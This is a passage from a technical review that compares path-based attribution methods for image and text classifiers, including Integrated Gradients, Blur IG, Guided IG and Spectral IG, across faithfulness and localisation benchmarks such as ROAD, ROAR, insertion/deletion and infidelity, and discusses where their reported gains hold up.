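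The paper presents this as evidence that Spectral IG is robust, since its scores vary by 0.032 across the baselines, while the straight line's vary by 0.147. That is useful to someone who has to start from a black baseline. But it also means that Spectral IG's large lead in the main comparison is mostly due to the use of a poor baseline.

The overlap setting suggests why. With an overlap of up to 0.5, the strongest component of the photograph is complete before the weakest ones appear. Above 0.5, they appear partly together. On the pets, average DiffID drops from 0.568 at an overlap of 0.5 to 0.426 at 0.6, close to the straight line's 0.416. On ImageNet, it drops from 0.365 to 0.276. The paper attributes the drop to the path becoming too similar to the straight line, but the decline should then be gradual. More likely, the path from black first builds a coarse picture and then adds detail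 to it, much as a straight line from a blurred copy does. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the flowers the drop is only from 0.279 to 0.269.

In two earlier results, much of the improvement came from the choice of baseline. In the synthetic test of IG², straight paths from reference images did almost as well as IG². On the silicon wafers, nearly all of the localisation gain came from the baseline, though the path also improved insertion.

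Singhi and Kumari ran a much larger comparison of the straight line and Guided IG, both from a black baseline with 128 steps, on ten ImageNet networks with at least 33,000 photographs for each. Guided IG had the higher insertion score on eight networks, with an average of 0.130 against 0.113 for the straight line. On the Accuracy Information Curve, Guided IG scored lower on all ten, with an average of 0.088 against 0.139. It also scored lower on all ten when they replaced the curve's information estimate with a measure of structural similarity.

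One possible reason is that insertion measures how many pixels have been restored, while the curve measures how much information they add. A single sharp pixel on a blurred background adds a lot of information for one pixel, so a map with scattered peaks could do well per pixel but badly per unit of information. Singhi and Kumari don't test this explanation. The result also varies across set-ups. Kapishnikov and colleagues had found a small gain for Guided IG on the softmax version of the curve, using an Inception network and averaging over black and white baselines.

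In the same study, Singhi and Kumari noticed that Guided IG's maps looked starkly different when they ran the code on a GPU and on a CPU. The greedy rule makes this plausible, because a rounding error can change which pixel has the smallest gradient, and each choice affects the next. They then compressed the photographs as JPEGs at 75% quality and measured how much the maps changed. Guided IG's maps had the largest squared error of the three paths, and Blur IG's had the smallest. These errors are not normalized, so they depend on the scale of each map, but that should have favored Guided IG, whose objective is to keep absolute attributions small.

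### The replacement for a missing pixel

Wang and colleagues point out that removing pixels also adds noise, which can itself make the prediction fall. The choice of replacement pixels therefore matters. The Spectral IG paper applied ROAD, which fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels, to ImageNet maps for the same three networks. This tests whether the earlier order holds when the gaps are filled differently.

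ROAD can also remove the lowest-ranked pixels first, and the prediction should then change little until many pixels are gone. Like insertion, this keeps the highest-ranked pixels, so the two scores differ mainly in how they fill in the missing ones. The figures are averages over the three networks.

| Method | Deletion (low is good) | ROAD, highest first (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | ROAD, lowest first (high is good) |
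|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.094 | 0.067 | 0.291 | 0.258 |
| AGI | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.286 | 0.217 |
| IG² | 0.076 | 0.052 | 0.324 | 0.253 |
| Guided IG | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.341 | 0.245 |
| SAMP | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.338 | 0.189 |
| Blur IG | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.367 | 0.307 |
| Spectral IG | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.406 | 0.323 |

When the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, every alternative path beats the straight line on average, whatever values replace those pixels. These methods are better at finding a few pixels that are necessary for the prediction.

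At the lower end of the ranking, Guided IG, IG² and SAMP all beat the straight line on insertion but fall behind it on the corresponding ROAD score. SAMP goes from 0.047 ahead to 0.069 behind. The paper describes SAMP's maps as speckled, with isolated spikes, and SAMP's good insertion score seems to depend on how the test treats such maps. Only Blur IG and Spectral IG beat the straight line in all four columns of the table.

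Blur IG may have an advantage in these tests because they also use smoothed images. Martino and Tschiatschek suggested this about their own tests, which replace missing pixels with a local average over a window about a tenth as wide as the image. Blur IG ranks pixels by what happens as a blurred image becomes sharp, which is close to what the insertion test measures. Martino and Tschiatschek say only tests that replace pixels differently could settle the matter.

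ROAD doesn't settle whether Blur IG scores well because its path matches the test, since ROAD replaces pixels with a weighted average of their neighbours, which is also a kind of smoothing. Tests by Zhang and colleagues, who proposed SAMP, offer some evidence that the match matters. Blur IG did worse than the straight line on their deletion test, which painted pixels black. However, it was also slightly behind on their insertion test, which started from a blurred image. A match between path and test can't explain that result, so the match is probably only part of the reason for Blur IG's high scores elsewhere.

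The Spectral IG paper also reports CIFAR-10 results from ROAR, which replaces the top-ranked pixels with mean values and retrains the network. With half the pixels replaced, accuracy fell to about 30% for Spectral IG, lower than for any other method tested.

But ROAR measures the information in the remaining pixels, even if the original network didn't use it. If either ear of a dog is enough to identify its breed and the network uses only the left one, a faithful map marks the left ear. When that ear is removed, the retrained network learns to use the right one, accuracy stays high, and the faithful map gets a poor score. A map that covers the whole head scores better because both ears are removed. ROAR therefore favours maps with large connected areas over maps with a few precise points.

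The best reply to all these objections is that the tests have different flaws, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain why Spectral IG did well on the usual insertion and deletion tests, on ROAD and on retraining (ROAR). However, smooth maps may have an advantage in both ROAD and ROAR, which weakens this reply.

### Agreement with boxes and outlines

The same comparison includes three localisation scores for ImageNet. In the pointing game, Spectral IG averages 66.9% hits, Blur IG 64.8%, Guided IG 60.4% and integrated gradients 58.4%. The published rates all correspond to whole numbers of hits out of 330 photographs for ResNet18, 362 for VGG16 and 360 for InceptionV3. If those were the sample sizes, Spectral IG beat Blur IG by 240 hits to 239 on VGG16 and by 223 to 217 on ResNet18. Both leads are too small to show which method is better without a test on more photographs.

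The second score is the area shared by the highlighted region and a human-drawn box, divided by the total area the two cover. Averaged over the networks, AGI scores highest at 0.497, followed by Spectral IG (0.492), Blur IG (0.484), the straight line (0.481), Guided IG (0.437) and SAMP (0.362). According to the paper's text, Spectral IG ranks first on ResNet18 and InceptionV3 and second on VGG16, but in the paper's table AGI is slightly ahead of it on InceptionV3 and two methods are ahead of it on VGG16.

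AGI ranks first on box overlap, but it has a lower DiffID than the straight line in seven of the nine settings and a worse overall ROAD score on all three networks. Guided IG raises average DiffID on ImageNet from 0.197 to 0.278 but lowers box overlap on every network. Box overlap can therefore rise while DiffID and ROAD, which use the network, get worse. This is probably because AGI spreads its attributions widely, which fills more of the box, while Guided IG concentrates them on fewer pixels.

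The third score uses outlines from SAM 2, a model that segments objects without naming their class, instead of the human boxes. Spectral IG again scores highest, with an average overlap of 0.232, compared with 0.217 for Blur IG and 0.197 for integrated gradients. The SAM 2 outlines can contain errors.

Older localisation results are also hard to check. Singhi and Kumari wanted to reproduce them but gave up. They found that the Blur IG paper, the Guided IG paper and later work did not specify which of the three versions of the ImageNet segmentation data was used. They could not find public code for the scores either.

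### Sharpness measured beside faithfulness

Martino and Tschiatschek measure sharpness directly, alongside the other scores, for 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks. Their sparseness score is the Gini index, which is 0 if all attributions have the same size and approaches 1 as the attribution concentrates in a few pixels. For four pixels, attributions of $(1,1,1,1)$ give 0 and $(0,0,0,4)$ gives 0.75.

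They also report magnitude aligned scoring, which takes the share of confidence regained at each step and subtracts its difference from the share of attribution restored. If a step brings confidence back to 60% and the restored pixels hold 50% of the attribution, the step scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the pixels hold 90%, it scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The table averages their results over the six networks. SmoothGrad here averages plain gradients, so it has no baseline or path.

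| Method | Sparseness | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Magnitude aligned insertion (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.622 | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.546 | 0.195 |
| AGI | 0.488 | 0.473 | 0.276 | 0.492 | 0.134 |
| IG² | 0.730 | 0.475 | 0.251 | 0.535 | 0.133 |
| Guided IG | 0.661 | 0.559 | 0.206 | 0.575 | 0.160 |
| Blur IG | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.145 | 0.643 | 0.142 |
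| SmoothGrad | 0.537 | 0.600 | 0.165 | 0.576 | 0.133 |

The results show no sign that sharper maps tend to be more faithful. IG² has the sharpest maps in the table, but its insertion score is lower than the straight-line path's on all six networks. SmoothGrad's maps are more diffuse than the straight-line path's, yet it does better on both insertion and deletion on all six. Across the six methods, the correlation between sparseness and the gap between insertion and deletion is 0.04, though six methods are too few for a precise estimate.

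Making a single method sharper also does not seem to make it more faithful. When Martino and Tschiatschek removed the smoothness terms from FRInGe, its sparseness on ResNet-18 rose from 0.706 to 0.785, but its insertion score fell from 0.492 to 0.347, below the 0.415 of ordinary integrated gradients.

On these tests, Guided IG and Blur IG improve on the straight line in both sharpness and faithfulness. Their maps are somewhat sparser, and they score better on insertion and deletion for every network. But SmoothGrad beats Guided IG on insertion and deletion for every network, so a good ranking of pixels doesn't require a path. SmoothGrad lacks completeness, though, so its attributions can't be read as shares of a total.

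The infidelity column appears to favour AGI and IG², but the measure doesn't suit path methods. It adds small random noise $\delta$ to the photograph, uses the attributions $a$ to predict the change in output, and averages the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(\delta^\top a - (F(x) - F(x-\delta))\big)^2\Big].$$

For $F = 2x_1$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, every path method gives $x_1$ an attribution of 6, which is the correct share of the output. For $\delta = 0.1$, the measure predicts a change of 0.6 when the true change is 0.2, a squared error of 0.16. A blank map predicts no change and has a squared error of only 0.04.

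Infidelity therefore tests whether attributions behave like gradients, and it penalises large attributions heavily. Geodesic IG, for example, has an infidelity between 3,810 and 6,290, although it beats the straight line on insertion and deletion for all six networks. AGI, IG² and SmoothGrad have low infidelity, and their scores are almost the same on each network. That would happen if their attributions were so small that all three methods predicted almost no change in the output. Their low infidelity is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness.

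The Spectral IG paper also describes its maps as better aligned with human perception. It supports this with example pictures, not judgements collected from people. The pictures can show that a map is less noisy, but the results above give little reason to infer anything more from that.

### Results on text

The gains on photographs don't transfer to the four text settings in the Spectral IG paper, which use 500 examples from each of two film-review datasets. In these settings, the path methods blur or decompose the matrix of word embeddings as if it were an image.

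| Method | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BERT-base, SST-2 | BERT-base, IMDb | BERT-large, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.195 |
| IG | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.228 | 0.162 |
| Blur IG | 0.229 | 0.237 | 0.168 | 0.155 |
| Spectral IG, overlap 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.155 | 0.171 |

Blur IG has a lower DiffID than the straight line in all four settings, and Spectral IG at its usual overlap is lower in three. On BERT-large, gradient × input beats every path. A blurred photograph still shows the broad shapes, but blurring text mixes the numbers for neighbouring words, and the result has no clear meaning. The coarse-to-fine paths seem to succeed on images because blurring preserves those shapes. If they worked simply by keeping the integral away from unreliable gradients, at least some of the benefit would probably appear in text.

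### Which gains hold up across scores

In an average, a large win on one network can hide losses on the others, so the next table counts the settings in which each path beat the straight line. The first three rows come from the Spectral IG paper. A dash means the study didn't test the method. The ROAD gap is the lowest-first score minus the highest-first score.

| Score | Blur IG | Guided IG | AGI | IG² | Spectral IG |
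|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffID, three collections | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| ROAD gap, ImageNet | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Box overlap, ImageNet | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Insertion, Martino and Tschiatschek | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | – |
| Deletion, Martino and Tschiatschek | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | – |
| Insertion, Singhi and Kumari | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | – | – | – |
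| Accuracy Information Curve, Singhi and Kumari | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

Spectral IG scores best in every comparison, but all its results come from the group that designed it. Most also use a black baseline, where its advantage is largest. An independent test with a blurred or mean-colour baseline would show how much of the gain comes from the path.

Blur IG has the broadest support from independent groups. It improves several kinds of score, although some margins are tiny, such as its lead of 0.0001 in box overlap on InceptionV3. The main exception is Singhi and Kumari's insertion test, where results depended heavily on the network. Blur IG raised the score from 0.038 to 0.202 on MobileNetV2 but lowered it from 0.127 to 0.080 on DenseNet121. Software may be part of the reason, as with the gap between VGG16 and VGG19 in the same study.

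Guided IG's gains are mostly confined to one kind of score. It does well, particularly on ImageNet, when the score is based on the number of pixels needed to destroy or restore the prediction. It does worse when the score is based on the estimated information in those pixels, and on two of three networks it does worse when ROAD removes the least important pixels first. These results are consistent with a map that identifies a few influential pixels well but orders the rest poorly. Such a map can still help someone find small changes that would break the prediction.

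AGI beats integrated gradients in some studies and loses to it in others. Pan and colleagues reported nearly double the insertion score of integrated gradients, and AGI also came out ahead in two later studies, of IDG and of local path integration. In Martino and Tschiatschek's tests, it was behind on both insertion and deletion for every network, though it nearly tied on VGG-19 insertion, at 0.448 against 0.450. The choice of output can't explain the difference by itself, because Martino and Tschiatschek explained logits and the Spectral IG paper explained probabilities, and AGI did poorly in both. The number of false classes is also an unlikely cause, at least in the Spectral IG paper, which used ten, enough for most of the insertion gain that Pan and colleagues had measured. The method of filling removed pixels and the details of the adversarial search are still possible causes, and varying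 one at a time on a single network could tell them apart.
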